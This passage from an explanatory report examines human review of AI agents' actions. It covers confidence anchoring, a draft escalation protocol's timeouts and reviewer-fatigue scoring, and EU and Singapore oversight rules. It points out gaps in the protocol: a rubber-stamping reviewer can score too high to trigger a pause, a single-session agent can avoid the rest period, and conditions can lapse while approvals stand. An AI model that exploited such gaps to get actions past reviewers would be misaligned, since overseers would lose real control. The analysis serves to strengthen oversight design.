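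An agent's confidence may also anchor its reviewers' confidence, so an overconfident agent could make them overconfident too. In a randomised experiment in *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues found that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's. The effect could persist after the AI was no longer involved, but immediate feedback on whether decisions were correct weakened it.

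AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings*, which is vendor guidance and not an experimental result, distinguishes between two kinds of review. The agent's confidence can help a reviewer judge whether a recommendation is correct. It helps less when the reviewer has to decide whether to permit a risky action, because the agent would not have proposed an action it considered wrong. For decisions about risky actions, AWS recommends independent signals, such as a warning that the action is unusual. It also cautions that reviewers may trust unexplained scores too much.

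For the factory, a plain-language reason would probably be more useful than the number 0.914. The request could read, "The terms are eight days old and the recheck failed. Please confirm the price and delivery date with the supplier." The buyer would then know what to check, without being swayed by a high score.

### The Human Escalation Mechanism draft

*The Human Escalation Mechanism (HEM) for Agentic AI Systems* (Sato, 2026) turns many of these choices into a detailed protocol. Like Sato's proposal for adjusting agents' authority, it is an individual Internet-Draft without IETF endorsement. Its IETF page listed no publication stream in June 2026. The text is still changing. The sixth version restored several sections missing from the fifth, including the whole timeout model. The seventh, from September 2026, made only editorial changes.

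When a rule or the agent triggers an escalation, the controlling software puts the session into a pending state. It then rejects every change the agent attempts, even those that policy would normally allow. The agent can still plan and read the current state. The reviewer receives the agent's goal, requested action and stated confidence, along with the current state of the order or other object. None of the standard fields gives the age of the evidence, so the factory would have to add it.

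The protocol can update a request while the request waits for review. If the factory has defined a price rise as a condition to watch and the price goes up, the software adds the rise to the pending request and sends the request to the reviewer again. If someone cancels the larger project that the order belongs to, the software ends the session and tells the reviewers.

A reviewer can approve the action, approve it with conditions, choose a different action, end the session or ask for more time. Reviewers can also authorise more resources for a task that is running short. After an approval, the software checks its policy again, and a prohibition overrides the reviewer. An action that the policy permits runs immediately, so an approval without conditions has no expiry date.

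A reviewer's conditions can have a time limit, after which the software evaluates new actions without them. This is risky because, although an action that needed a special permission will stop, one that had a maximum price can continue without it. The factory would need the whole approval to expire with the condition.

The organisation sets how long each reviewer has to answer, with a minimum of 60 seconds. It must also choose in advance what happens if a reviewer doesn't answer in time: the software can contact the next person, suspend the order, end the session or approve the action automatically. The draft prohibits automatic approval for actions the organisation has classed as high-value, and for cases that policy sent to a person. If nobody on the list answers, the software must suspend the order or end the session.

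With three reviewers and a limit of one day each, an unanswered request takes three days to reach the end of the list. Each reviewer can also ask once for an extension as long as the original limit, so the wait can reach six days. An order escalated on day eight would then be 14 days old, with a score of 0.86.

The draft's fatigue check gives each reviewer a readiness score from 0 to 1. By default, response speed counts for 25% of the score. Time on duty, written reasons and variety in the decisions count for 20% each, and signs of emotional strain count for 15%. If the score falls below 0.40 and there is another warning sign, such as three approvals in under ten seconds each, the software stops accepting the reviewer's approvals for 30 minutes.

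Sato illustrates the check with an invented purchasing agent that sends 47 requests in 90 minutes. After 40 approvals, the reviewer's response time has dropped from 45 seconds to under 3. The default formula might not catch this. A reviewer who approves everything within three seconds scores zero for speed and variety, but full marks on the other measures would still bring the total to 0.55, which is too high to trigger a pause.

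The measure of variety can also give careful reviewers a low score. Ten identical decisions in a row score zero, but if 90% of the escalated orders are correct, a perfect reviewer has a 35% chance of approving all of the next ten.

A rule in the June version of Sato's draft causes a further problem. If more than 40% of the requests behind the low score came from one agent session in the previous 15 minutes, the software must raise an alert about a possible attack instead of enforcing the rest period. This is meant to stop an attacker from deliberately exhausting a reviewer. But in Sato's example a single purchasing agent sends all the requests, so if it sends them in one session, the reviewer could carry on approving. The June version also requires a second reviewer to be available during rest periods, which is sensible for any organisation that uses them.

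Planting errors would measure the buyer's attention more directly. If the factory adds 20 orders with known mistakes to the queue over several weeks and the buyer catches 12, the detection rate is about 60%, whatever the buyer's speed. The software must prevent the planted orders from going out. Sato leaves the difference between genuine and nominal oversight for a later document.

### What the law requires

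Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act doesn't specify how those people should maintain their skills once AI does the routine work.

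Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. One exception is remote biometric identification, where at least two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. An ordinary agent that buys spare parts is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

Under the Act's original text, most high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A company should check the amended text for the date that applies to its system.

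Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if that decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

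A high confidence score doesn't remove these rights, so Article 22 can apply even if an agent refuses someone a loan with a confidence of 0.999. A token click doesn't count as human involvement. European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The factory's order for a part normally falls outside Article 22 because it doesn't decide anything about a person.

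The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) has a framework, known as SAFR, for controlling financial agents while they run. PYMNTS's *Your Bank's AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip* reports that MAS developed it with eight financial and payments companies. The software checks each proposed action against the rules, and the possible outcomes include running it, running it with a flag for review, and pausing it. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore MAS publishes agentic AI safeguards for financial institutions* (2026) notes that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation.

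The second document sets out AI risk management guidelines for all financial institutions. Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry, *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, gives 7 October 2026 as the date of issue. The parts on management oversight and risk management systems take effect on 7 October 2027, and the controls over an AI system's life cycle a year later. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) lists human oversight among the life-cycle controls in the proposed version, so the provisions on review of individual systems probably take effect on the later date.

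Neither Article 14 nor Article 22 sets a numerical confidence floor. The published summaries of Singapore's guidelines don't mention one, and Fintech News Singapore reports that MAS wants institutions to apply its principles in proportion to their risks. Sato's draft sets a default threshold for a reviewer's fatigue but leaves the confidence floor to the organisation that runs the agent.
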